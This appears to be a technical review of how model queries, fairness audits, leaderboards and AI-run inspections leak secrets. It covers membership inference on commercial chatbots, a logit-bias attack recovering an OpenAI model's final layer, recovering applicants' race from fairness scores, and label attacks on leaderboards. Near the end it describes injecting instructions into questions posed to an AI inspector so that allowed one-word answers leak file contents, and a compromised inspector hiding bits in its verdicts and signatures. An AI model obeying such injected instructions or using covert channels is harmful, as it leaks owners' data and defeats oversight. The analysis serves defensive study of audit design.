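Both papers tested three commercial models on 120 presumed members and 120 non-members, each 32 words long, from WikiMIA-25, a set of Wikipedia texts that Yi and Li compiled. Both drew ten samples per word in each condition. The table shows the percentage of members each attack found at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

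| Attack | Run by | Claude-4.5-Haiku | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIA, similarity | Yi and Li | 51.3 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| SimMIA, similarity | Niu and colleagues | 6.2 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| SimMIA, exact matches | Yi and Li | 37.2 | 32.7 | 71.7 |
| SimMIA, exact matches | Niu and colleagues | 6.2 | 30.2 | 73.3 |
| Estimated word probabilities | Niu and colleagues | 22.1 | 36.5 | 67.3 |

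The headline result of Niu and colleagues is the average of the last row, 42.0 per cent. At these rates, more than 99 per cent of positive results would be false if only one text in 1,000 were a member. The attack took about 240,000 requests per model, or roughly 1,000 per text. It cost $78 for Gemini, $241 for Claude and $267 for GPT-5-Chat, or roughly $0.30 to $1.10 per text.

The results for Claude are hard to trust. The same attack on the same benchmark found 51.3 per cent of members in one paper and 6.2 per cent in the other. Yi and Li used a date-stamped version of Claude, so an unannounced update probably doesn't explain the difference unless the second team used another version. The two teams set aside different numbers of texts to use as prefixes, and Yi and Li found that the choice of these texts affects the outcome. The test also has fewer than 120 non-members, so a false positive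 rate of 5 per cent means at most six false alarms, and one or two unusual texts can move the threshold.

The exact-match version is the most informative for an inspection because it uses only one bit of each reply, whether the sampled word was correct. On GPT-5-Chat, it found more members than any other attack in the table. In a larger test on Pythia-6.9B, Niu and colleagues replaced the similarity measure in their own attack with exact matching, and the AUC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.76 and 0.81, so most of the signal remained. At ten samples per word, SimMIA needs roughly 700 such bits per text, so a rival could get the same evidence from about 700 verdicts on whether the model's next word matched.

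### Membership or date

These attacks may not be detecting membership. Nobody outside the companies knows what GPT-5-Chat or Claude trained on, so researchers use dates to label texts as members or non-members. In WikiMIA-25, the presumed members are about events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members are about events added between March and September 2025. The newer texts mention different people and events, so a test could separate the groups without detecting anything about training. Labeling every text that contains "2025" as a non-member would classify many texts correctly without querying the model.

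*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that such "blind" methods, which never use the model, can far outperform published attacks on the same benchmarks. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover et al., 2026) summarises earlier work in which many attacks on language models performed close to chance once members and non-members came from the same distribution.

Hallinan and colleagues provide the clearest test on commercial models. An earlier benchmark, WikiMIA-24, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with different articles from after March 2024. Hallinan and colleagues built a harder benchmark based on it that compares two versions of the same article, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later, so that the topics are the same. They also kept the lengths within 20 per cent of each other. The table gives the AUC for coverage.

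| Model | Different articles | Two versions of one article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-65B (open) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of the apparent success against GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. The attack may have mainly detected differences in topic and date, or the new test may be harder for any attack, because a model trained on the old version of an article has already learned much of the new one. The scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and LLaMA-65B hardly changed, so near-duplicates don't always defeat the attack. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that more recent models are more robust to membership inference. That fits the second column, but in the first column GPT-4 and GPT-4o look much more exposed than GPT-3.5.

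The texts that SimMIA and its successor place before the text under test may make the problem worse. On Pythia-6.9B, the estimated word probabilities alone gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, and adding both kinds of text raised this to about 0.85. The added non-member texts are recent, like the non-members under test. Seven articles about recent events may make an eighth easier to predict, whatever the model trained on. When Yi and Li replaced their non-member texts with Wikipedia articles from MIMIR, an older benchmark, SimMIA's AUC fell from 0.70–0.75 to 0.50–0.52. They attribute the drop to a difference in domain, but both sets came from Wikipedia, so the difference in date seems at least as likely a cause.

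Some evidence points the other way. The attack by Niu and colleagues still reached an AUC of 0.75 when it used synthetic texts as prefixes instead of benchmark articles. It also did well on MIMIR, which takes members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, a public collection of text. MIMIR avoids the deliberate gap in dates, but it works only for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia. On the same benchmark, PETAL averaged 0.67 against Pythia-6.9B, ranging from 0.54 on web pages to 0.87 on computer code. He and colleagues report results on both kinds of benchmark and argue that telling members from newer non-members is still useful in practice. That may be true for someone who wants to know when a model's training data ends, but it would not help a publisher find out which of two articles from the same week a developer had copied.

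Zhu and Yang ask instead whether the training data contained information about a particular person or organisation, since short mentions of a name depend less on the style of one text. Their best method reached an AUC of 0.97 for people. Their theory assumes that a model never invents correct facts about someone it has not encountered. It also assumes that the model cannot look anything up, so it would not cover a chatbot with web search.

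Several papers from 2026 try to fix the measurements. *CheckMIABench* compares texts used before a certain point in a model's training with texts used only after it, which come from the same distribution. This requires saved copies of the model from partway through training and a public record of the training data. Developers of open models such as Pythia and OLMo have released both. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* treats the difference between texts inside and outside the training data as a bias to correct statistically, and reports that this bias systematically makes models seem to have memorised more than they have.

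*OLMo-Detect* (2026) found a less regular pattern when it compared attacks on two versions of a benchmark, with and without a difference between the groups, across seven kinds of text. For every attack that works without labelled training examples, the AUC changed significantly on at least three kinds of text, and the largest change for each attack ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. The difference did not always help the attacker. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the AUC of the basic perplexity attack by 0.29 and lowered that of a variant by 0.31. If that holds generally, nobody can correct the commercial results by subtracting a fixed amount. Attacks that use probabilities changed the most, and PETAL and the two sampling attacks try to reconstruct those probabilities.

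### The last layer of OpenAI's models

An attack on weights, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), has produced firmer results. It started from the model's output instead of its input. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, where h is the model's *width*. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while widths are typically in the thousands.

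An attacker can use this difference in size to find the width. If h were 2, every list of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, so a third would add nothing new. The attacker therefore collects score lists for many random prompts and counts how many are independent. This count was within one of the true width for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 against a nominal width of 768, and the researchers showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

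No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the scores, but several returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens and let users set a *logit bias*. This is a number that the service adds to a chosen token's score, for instance to discourage a word. If zᵢ is the original score of token i and bᵢ its bias, then

log pᵢ = zᵢ + bᵢ − C,

where C is the same for every token in that reply. An attacker can use a large bias to push an obscure token into the list of likely ones and read off its log-probability. Subtracting the log-probability of another token in the same reply removes C, and subtracting the known biases leaves the difference between their original scores.

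Even a service that returned only the top token would leak these score differences if users could still add a bias to a token's score. Suppose "cat" is the top token with a score of 12.0 and "zebra" has 7.3. "Zebra" takes over once its bias exceeds 4.7, and the attacker can find that point by binary search, checking only whether "zebra" came first in each reply. For biases between 0 and 100, 14 replies locate it to within 0.01.

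To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs the scores of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million scores. At 14 queries per score, this simple version of the attack takes about 59 million queries. If each reply listed log-probabilities for five tokens, one query could measure four scores relative to the fifth, and about a million queries would be enough. Restricting the output to one token would make the attack require over 50 times as many queries, but would not stop it.

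Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed for the first time that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. They call the matrix a relatively small part of the model, but a model's width often indicates its total size, which OpenAI had declined to publish for GPT-4.

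OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, so the prices apply only to earlier versions of those services. The weakness came from combining two features that were each harmless enough on their own. Laboratory experiments on label-only attacks would not have revealed it, because they are designed for an interface that returns a label and lets the user change only the input.

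### Knowing whether an attack succeeded

The extraction result is also more credible than the membership results because OpenAI checked it. The researchers obtained permission before recovering the weights, confirmed with the company that the attack had succeeded, and then deleted the data. No developer has similarly confirmed the results of the membership tests on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini or Claude. The success rates reported for those tests measure how well an attack separates old Wikipedia text from new. Membership may account for only part of that success, and the size of that part is unknown.

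Researchers know which texts open models such as Pythia were trained on, so they can remove differences in date between training texts and other texts, and count an attack's actual errors. But the Pythia and OLMo models in *CheckMIABench* have at most 7 billion parameters, and results on them may not carry over to much larger commercial models. These results also don't show what a company's interface lets customers do, what an attack would cost, or how quickly the company would respond.

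A developer that cooperates with an inspection could supply what both kinds of experiment lack. Niu and colleagues suggest that in an authorised audit, the developer could provide texts from its training data, or marked documents it had deliberately inserted, along with new private documents it had never used. If the two sets matched in date, topic and style, the inspector could measure how often an attack on the real model was right. Before agreeing to give any answers, the developer would learn what a rival could infer from them.

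## Leakage measured in audits and benchmark competitions

In an inspection, a trusted party looks at secret data and answers questions about it. Fairness audits and machine-learning competitions already work this way, and researchers have measured how much the answers reveal. The secret data may belong to the auditor instead of the developer, in which case the developer is the one who can extract it.

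### Recovering race from fairness scores

Lenders may not ask about an applicant's race when they decide on credit, yet they have to show that their decisions do not discriminate. Many therefore have developers build the model without seeing anyone's race, and a compliance team that holds the race data tests it. The developers can ask the team how fair each version of the model is before they choose one. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, show that the developers can use the answers to work out the race of everyone in the test data.

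One common measure of fairness is the *statistical parity gap*, the share of one group that the model accepts minus the share of the other. Suppose the test data covers 90 White and 10 Black applicants, and the developers know everything about them except their race. They submit a model that accepts one applicant and refuses everybody else. The gap is 1/90 (+1.1 percentage points) if that applicant is White and −1/10 (−10 points) if the applicant is Black. The developers can thus learn the applicant's race and the sizes of both groups from a single query.

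A compliance team would probably notice a model that accepts only one person. But the developers can submit an ordinary model that refuses the target, then a copy that differs only in accepting the target. The gap changes by the same +1.1 or −10 points, and the two models are almost equally accurate.

To learn everyone's race, the developers treat each answer as an equation. Let hᵢ(xⱼ) be model i's output for person j, for example 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse". The gap for model i is then

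gapᵢ = hᵢ(x₁)v₁ + hᵢ(x₂)v₂ + … + hᵢ(xₙ)vₙ,

where vⱼ is 1/N₁ if person j belongs to the first group, which has N₁ members, and −1/N₀ if the person belongs to the other, which has N₀. The developers know the outputs and the gaps, so only the n values of v are unknown. With n models, none of whose lists of outputs is a combination of the others, they can solve for all of them. Copies of one model that each change a different person's decision normally meet this condition.

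If one group is much smaller than the other, far fewer queries are enough. The developers first calculate what each gap would be if every person counted as a member of the larger group. Subtracting this from the reported gap leaves a new list of unknowns that is zero for everyone except members of the smaller group. *Compressed sensing*, a technique from signal processing, can recover such a list from a small number of measurements by finding the list with the smallest total size that fits them all. The number of queries it needs is

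O(N_k log(n/N_k)),

where N_k is the size of the smaller group and O means "up to a constant factor". The method requires the models' outputs to vary randomly. Hamman and colleagues took a model that gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and made copies by adding a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to every score.

The test used the Adult dataset, the same census records as the membership experiments, and kept only people recorded as White or Black. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Forty noisy copies of it were 86.2 per cent accurate on average and differed very little from one another, so none would have looked suspicious. With 100 people in the test data, 25 queries gave the right race 63 per cent of the time, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Forty queries gave the right race for everyone. With 1,000 people, 300 queries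 gave the right race 79 per cent of the time, and 400 gave it for everyone.

These results fit the formula well. Black people made up 10.4 per cent of the data, so N_k log(n/N_k), using natural logarithms, is about 24 for 100 people and 235 for 1,000. The two attacks that identified everyone each used about 1.7 times that many queries.

Even if the compliance team reported only the size of the gap, and not which group it favours, the developers could sort everyone into two groups with n queries. To tell which group is which, they would only need to know one person's race or which group is smaller. Other fairness measures leak in similar ways. One exception is a measure that compares only people whose correct outcome is positive, such as borrowers who repaid, because it reveals nothing about the rest.

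### The same attack with pass or fail

Hamman and colleagues point out that their setting extends to an outside auditor who tells an institution whether its model passes a fairness test. Their experiments used exact gaps, but a one-word verdict may not be much safer. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows why.

Suppose a test covers 500 people in group A and 500 in group B, and a model passes if the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 5 percentage points. A developer's model accepts 250 people in A (50 per cent) and 225 in B (45 per cent), so it just passes. The developer can then learn the group of someone the model refused by changing that refusal to an acceptance and requesting a new verdict. If the person is in A, the gap rises to 5.2 points and the model fails. If the person is in B, the gap falls to 4.8 points and the model passes.

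The developer can repeat this for each of the other refused applicants, starting from the original model each time. For accepted applicants, it changes the acceptance to a refusal and reads the verdict the other way round. After 999 verdicts it knows everyone's group, since it can work out the last person's from the group sizes. By the counting bound, any method needs at least 995 verdicts, because there are about 2^995 ways to divide 1,000 people into two equal groups.

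The developer can also easily find a model exactly at the limit, starting from one model that passes and one that fails. It lists the people for whom the two models' decisions differ, at most 1,000, and considers the sequence of models made by changing the passing model's decisions to the failing model's, one person at a time. The verdict must flip somewhere in this sequence, and binary search finds such a flip within ten queries. Each change moves the gap by exactly 0.2 points, so the last model to pass before the flip has a gap of exactly 5. The developer may not know at first which group this model favours, but knowing one person's group is enough to find out.

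The attack works only if the auditor uses the same people every time and the developer knows who they are. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that a compliance team might use a different test set from the developers', but warn that this set might represent the population less well. The attack also requires exact verdicts. If the auditor's measurement of the gap varied at random by half a point, a change of 0.2 points would no longer reveal the answer in one query.

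### Noisy answers

Hamman and colleagues propose a defence called Attribute-Conceal, which adds random noise to each reported gap so that the answers satisfy differential privacy for each person's race. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, bases the amount of noise on the largest effect one person could have in any dataset. That includes datasets where a group has only two members and reclassifying one person could move the gap by about 50 points, so the noise has to be very large. Attribute-Conceal bases the noise mainly on the sizes of the actual groups, with a safety margin so that the amount of noise does not itself reveal too much.

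The table shows the results on the Adult data for the query counts that had been enough to identify everyone. Errors are in percentage points, and "race recovered" is again the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the two groups.

| People | Queries | ε | Error, Attribute-Conceal | Error, Laplace | Race recovered, Attribute-Conceal | Race recovered, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
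| 100 | 40 | 5 | 7.8 | 66.0 | 55 | 57 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 1.2 | 23.7 | 49 | 43 |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 67 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 5 | 14.0 | 89.3 | 52 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 10 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 52 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0.02 | 5.4 | 55 | 49 |

Attribute-Conceal had much smaller errors than the Laplace mechanism and made the attack little better than guessing in most cases. Its average error of 7.8 points would still be too large for enforcing a limit of 5. At an ε of 100 the answers were very accurate, but an ε that large provides no meaningful formal privacy guarantee.

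The reported errors also look too small. For 40 queries about 100 people, ten of them in the smaller group, the paper's formula at an ε of 100 adds enough noise to make half of the answers wrong by more than 27 points, but the table gives an average error of 0.07. The published figure may measure something other than the error of a single answer, such as an average in which positive and negative errors cancel out. Until that is clear, the results are weak evidence that a compliance team can have both a real guarantee and useful answers to dozens of questions.

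The formula requires so much noise because every answer uses the race data again, so the noise in each answer has to grow with the number of queries. Differentially private training does not have this problem, because later queries use only the finished model.

### Hidden labels on leaderboards

In competitions on platforms such as Kaggle, the examiner also has a secret, because the organiser publishes the test inputs but withholds the correct labels. Participants submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. Participants can learn the withheld labels from these scores.

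A precise score can reveal many labels at once. *Attack RMSE Leaderboard* (2018) describes an attack on competitions that score submissions by root-mean-square error, which squares the error on each item, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose there are three hidden labels, each 0 or 1. The attacker first submits all zeros, and the score reveals the sum of the squared labels. The attacker then submits 1, 2 and 4, and uses both scores to calculate 1 × the first label + 2 × the second + 4 × the third. If the result is 5, the labels must be 1, 0 and 1. The method works for longer lists if the score has enough digits. Otherwise, the attacker can recover the labels a section at a time.

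Rounding the scores would stop this attack, but not the one that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe for labels that are 0 or 1:

1. The attacker submits many random lists of labels.
2. It keeps the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
3. For each item, it takes the label that most of the kept lists chose.

A random list that scores above one half agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance. Each kept list is therefore very weak evidence about every label, and the majority vote combines many such lists into a better guess. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the final list beats guessing by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The scores need only be accurate to about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, and Kaggle rounded them to 0.001 of a percentage point.

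The attacker uses only one bit of each score: whether the list got at least half of the labels right. A "pass" or "fail" verdict against a 50 per cent limit would therefore work just as well. If the attacker also flips the labels in the lists that failed and includes them in the vote, a standard approximation suggests that 1,000 verdicts on a test with 1,000 hidden labels would raise the attacker's score from 50 to about 79 per cent, without the attacker learning anything about the task. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. The attack produced a list that scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

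An inspector with a secret test faces the same problem when a developer can submit revised models. If the developer knows the questions but not the expected answers, it learns something about those answers from each verdict, and a pass after many submissions may show only that it had enough attempts.

### Reporting only real improvements

Competitions have usually limited how often people can submit and how many digits of their score they see. Blum and Hardt propose a rule called the Ladder, which limits what a submission can reveal. If a new submission beats the participant's best score so far by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the participant cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

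The proof that this works is a version of the counting bound. An error rate can only fall from 100 per cent to zero, so with a margin η there can be at most about 1/η improvements. Everything the participant sees follows from which submissions were improvements and what the new scores were. After t submissions, this takes at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η)

bits to write down. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 358 bits for 1,000 submissions and 504 bits for 100,000. Separate pass/fail verdicts could carry up to 1,000 and 100,000 bits. A rule that repeats its last answer unless something important has changed can therefore leak less than one that gives a fresh one-bit verdict every time, even though the Ladder sometimes releases a whole score.

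The Ladder releases so little information that participants cannot push leaderboard scores far from their true values. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions k. Under Kaggle's method, the attack with random lists produces an error that grows with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can keep the error below the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/2), which leaves only a little room to improve on the Ladder.

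An organiser may not know what margin to choose, so the researchers also designed a version that sets its own. It requires each improvement to exceed the random variation expected between two submissions on the same test. They ran the attack against this version with the same 4,000 labels, but changed the attack so that only record-breaking lists counted in the vote. The final score was no further from the truth than the luckiest of the same number of random lists would normally be. Very few lists counted, because each new record makes the next one harder to achieve by luck.

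They also used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences in score were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. It is weaker evidence that the Ladder protects against overfitting, because hardly anyone in that competition had overfitted to the leaderboard.

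The Ladder is weaker against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of test labels needed to keep the error within a margin ε is proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. If a participant has ten accounts, the organiser needs about ten times as many labels. As one remedy, Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each new submission with the scores at every rank of the leaderboard, instead of keeping a separate record for each team.

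The method suits competitions because nobody needs the exact score of a losing entry. An inspector, however, usually has to give a definite answer about every model, including those that fail.

### Audits that compare people

When an auditor has no access to a model's weights and has to query it, the audit risks leaking the developer's model. An auditor that asks for the model's decision on one person at a time collects hard labels, which it could use to train a surrogate. In September 2026, researchers proposed a fairness audit that asks about pairs instead. The auditor names one person from each group, and the developer reports the difference between the two decisions. The answer is 1 if the model accepts only the first person, −1 if it accepts only the second, and 0 if it accepts or rejects both. Over many random pairs, the average answer equals the statistical parity gap.

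An auditor who gets an answer of 0 cannot tell whether the model accepted both people or refused both. In experiments, this audit exposed substantially fewer individual decisions than an audit that reconstructed the model by reading decisions one at a time. After 1,000 queries, it also generally estimated the gap more accurately, except where the other audit had reconstructed the model exactly.

Counting exposed decisions can overstate the protection. Suppose a model accepts 10 per cent of each group. For 18 per cent of random pairs the answer is 1 or −1, which reveals both decisions. For the other 82 per cent the answer is 0, which reveals neither with certainty, but the model refused both people in almost 99 per cent of those cases, so the auditor can guess that it did. The answer about a pair carries 0.86 bits of information on average, only 8 per cent less than the 0.94 bits from reading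 both decisions, even though the audit exposes 82 per cent fewer decisions with certainty.

An auditor that could choose its pairs freely could learn the remaining decisions. Once an answer of 1 shows that the model accepts someone in the first group, the auditor can pair that person with everyone in the second group. Each answer then reveals the decision for one person in the second group, with 0 meaning acceptance and 1 meaning refusal. The proposal restricts this by requiring the auditor to fix in advance how it will draw the pairs. The auditor may skip pairs it expects to be uninformative, but it may not change the method after seeing the answers.

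The researchers also prove that extracting the model from such comparisons is NP-hard. Their proof concerns an auditor who has a list of candidate models and wants to know whether a given number of comparisons could tell them all apart. Finding the smallest set of comparisons that does this may be very slow in the worst case, but a thief doesn't need the smallest set and may be satisfied with a roughly correct copy. The researchers also describe a case where the comparisons offer no protection. A simple linear classifier always gives an input and its mirror image opposite labels, so comparing the two reveals both labels. If the auditor may ask about such pairs, it can learn as much as it would from the labels themselves.

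## How much an inspector's verdicts could reveal

Fairness audits and leaderboards leak information because someone can change a question slightly and ask it again. An inspection of an AI developer might leak in the same way, depending on its rules, which vary considerably between proposals.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that gives some idea of what the rules might look like. A language model reads a company's private files inside a sealed part of a computer and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The outsider's AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones, choosing each based on earlier answers. Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 published research codebases, treating them as private, with five broad questions such as whether the code implements the method in its paper. The sealed area was simulated, and the model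 ran remotely. Each audit took 23 to 54 narrow questions.

The table sets these conditions beside those of the label attacks. The last column gives a rough judgement of which side reveals more.

| Condition | Label attacks | Inspection | Reveals more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The attacker | The recipient, the inspector or the agreement, usually with the developer's consent | Labels |
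| Number of answers | From one per record to about 100 billion for a small network | 23 to 54 in Rowstron's tests | Labels |
| Adaptive queries | Usually possible | Depends on the rules; possible in Rowstron's system | Labels, if the rules forbid them |
| How finely the question can vary | Tiny steps for images, whole tokens for text | Tiny steps for a numerical limit, whole words otherwise | Neither |
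| What the asker already knows | Similar data, often the architecture | The same, and perhaps suppliers and former staff in common | Verdicts |
| What an answer concerns | One input | One input, a total, a file or a line of code | Verdicts |

A developer's protection therefore comes mostly from having a say in which questions are asked and how many. Unlike the owner of a public classifier, the developer could approve each question before the auditor answers it, which Rowstron notes would be easy to arrange.

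A rival's prior knowledge can help it learn more from each verdict. Membership attackers can use surrogate models to replace thousands of queries with one. A competing developer is well placed to build such surrogates because it trains similar models on similar data and may have interviewed the engineers who built the inspected model.

### Three kinds of verdict

Some verdicts concern a single input, such as "Does the model refuse this request for a toxin recipe?" The inspector runs the request and reports what happened, so the verdict is a hard label with two classes, and all the label attacks apply to it directly. A rival that is allowed to choose the inputs can test for a training record with one prepared query if the target is a small image classifier, or with several hundred if the target is a language model and the record is a short text. The rival can also use the verdicts to train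 a surrogate that imitates how the developer's model decides what to refuse.

Other verdicts concern an aggregate property of a whole model or training run. Baker and colleagues give two examples of rules that would need them. One limits the number of operations used to train a model, and the other limits the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Such a verdict mainly reveals the property being checked. If a model passes a test of 500 prompts, a rival learns very little about how it answered any particular prompt.

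This protection disappears if the rival can edit the test. Suppose a model passes if it gives at most 25 dangerous answers to the 500 prompts, and it gives exactly 25. The rival replaces a prompt that it knows the model handles safely with a new one. The next verdict depends only on how the model answers the new prompt, so it is again a hard label for that prompt. Developers can use the same method to learn people's race from a fairness test.

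A verdict can also concern whether a dataset contains a particular item. Membership attacks try to answer questions such as "Is this patient's file in the training data?", but an inspector with access to the files can answer them without surrogates or thresholds. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, only about 6 per cent of the positive results from the *OSLO* attack on CIFAR-100 are right, compared with 100 per cent for an inspector who searches the data correctly.

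Questions about contents can also turn a fragment into a whole document. Suppose a rival knows the opening sentence of a confidential report and may ask whether the data contains that sentence followed by a letter between A and M. If the next character is one of 26 letters or a space, the rival can find it with at most five such verdicts, add it to the known text and repeat. A page of 3,000 characters takes at most 15,000 verdicts. A rival with a good language model would need far fewer, because it could guess most words from the first letter or two and use one verdict to confirm each guess.

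In practice, the boundary between these kinds depends on how broad the question is. "Is the data free of weapons texts?" covers a large category, and a pass reveals that the data contains no such texts. As the category narrows, the verdict comes closer to revealing whether the data contains a particular document.

### Three worked inspections

Suppose a rival knows that a training run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and that the true figure is 4 × 10^25. The inspector will report whether the run stayed within any limit the rival names. The rival searches as follows:

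| Limit (× 10^25 operations) | Verdict | Remaining range (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | pass | 1.00 to 10.0 |
| 3.16 | fail | 3.16 to 10.0 |
| 5.62 | pass | 3.16 to 5.62 |
| 4.22 | pass | 3.16 to 4.22 |
| 3.65 | fail | 3.65 to 4.22 |
| 3.92 | fail | 3.92 to 4.22 |
| 4.07 | pass | 3.92 to 4.07 |

Seven verdicts narrow the total to a range less than 4 per cent wide. A rival that already knew the total to within a factor of two, perhaps from the size of the developer's data centre, would need four verdicts to get below 5 per cent. Without that knowledge, a rival that had to submit all its limits in advance would need 127 to guarantee the same precision as the seven-verdict search in the table.

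This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An agreement that lowers its limit every year and rechecks the same model would produce a similar series of verdicts, only more slowly. The total can also reveal other facts, such as the model's size. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token. If the rival has heard that the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, it can work out that the model has about 440 billion parameters.

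In the next inspection, a developer has licensed text from three of 10,000 possible suppliers, and the inspector will answer questions such as "Is the training data free of text from these 5,000 suppliers?" There are about 167 billion ways to choose three suppliers, so by the counting bound, no method can always identify the right three with fewer than 38 verdicts.

A simple method comes close. The rival repeatedly halves the list, keeping a half that contains at least one of the three, until one supplier remains. This takes at most 14 verdicts. The rival then removes that supplier and starts again. Three searches take at most 42 verdicts, while asking about one supplier at a time could take nearly 10,000. If the rival didn't know there were three, it would need up to four more verdicts to check whether any remained. Laboratories use the same idea, called *group testing*, when they test pooled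 blood samples for a rare infection.

A ban on adaptive queries helps much less here than it does with compute limits. The rival can draw up 125 groups in advance, giving each supplier a one-in-four chance of being in each group. A pass clears every supplier in the group. After 125 verdicts, there is a better than 99 per cent chance that the passes have cleared everyone except the three.

Group testing works well only when few of the candidates are positive. If the developer had used 300 of the 10,000 suppliers, the minimum would rise to about 1,940 verdicts. The full list would then be fairly safe from an inspection with a few dozen questions. But the rival may only want to know whether the developer has a deal with one particular newspaper, and a single verdict is enough for that.

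A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits. A million verdicts can carry at most a million bits, the equivalent of 125,000 weights. At a million verdicts a day, copying the whole model would take at least about 22,000 years. If a thief needed only one bit per weight, as in the preliminary work that Scher and Thiergart cite, it would still take about 2,700 years. These limits hold whatever the questions are and whether or not the inspector is honest.

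A million bits is still a lot of information about anything smaller than the weights. It is equivalent to 125,000 characters of text, or about 40 pages of training code and engineers' notes. A developer would be seriously mistaken to assume that its methods were safe from a million verdicts because its weights were.

### Honest and compromised inspectors

An honest inspector's verdicts reveal only the true answers to the agreed questions, so the rival in the first two inspections learned only what it asked about. The developer can read the questions beforehand and, in cases as simple as these, work out what the answers might reveal.

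A compromised inspector, one secretly working for the recipient, can agree with the recipient that "pass" means 0 and "fail" means 1. It can then send any k bits of what it has seen in k verdicts, whatever the questions are, so the developer cannot detect the leak from their wording. Two hundred verdicts on harmless matters could convey the training compute to within 5 per cent (7 bits) and identify the three suppliers (38 bits). The remaining 155 bits could spell out 31 letters, enough for the name of a new training technique.

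The problem is older than AI. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry hidden messages. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a popular account based on Simmons's recollections, the Soviets could have built their signing device so that the Americans' own replies revealed the missiles' locations. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The same account reports that the US National Security Agency accepted the theory but thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice.

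Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that if a message carries r extra bits to prove that it is authentic, the sender and receiver can use some of them for a covert message. The visible message doesn't change, but the proof of authenticity becomes weaker by the number of bits they use.

An inspector will probably sign its verdicts. Rowstron's auditor uses Ed25519, a common scheme whose signatures are 512 bits long. A signer that departs from the standard procedure can hide information in such a signature and still produce a valid one. Rowstron calculates that a session of 40 questions with four possible answers each can leak at most 80 bits, but that figure counts only the answers. The limit holds only if the signing software does exactly what it should, which Rowstron relies on published code and the sealed hardware to guarantee.

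An AI inspector could also be compromised during an inspection. Rowstron warns that the outsider might hide instructions in a question to make the inspector disclose more than it should, so the prototype blocks any reply except the four permitted words. However, the filter doesn't check what the reply means. If a question contains an instruction such as "answer true if the third letter of the file is before N", and the inspector obeys, the reply "true" passes the filter even though it reveals information about the file.

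The developer has some protection because it knows its own model and data. If it can see the verdicts, it will notice when an inspector falsely reports that a run broke a limit. A careful spy would therefore lie only where honest inspectors might disagree. If 12 of 40 questions are debatable and the developer knows the correct answers to the rest, the spy can hide at most 12 bits in the verdicts.

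Debatable questions may be common. Rowstron repeated the audits with the wrong paper attached to each codebase. Every audit then concluded, correctly, that the code did not match the paper. The other three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and tested, so the swap should not have affected them, but 18 of their 63 conclusions changed. Errors like these make binary search harder for a rival with an honest inspector, but they also let a compromised inspector pass off a false verdict as an ordinary mistake.

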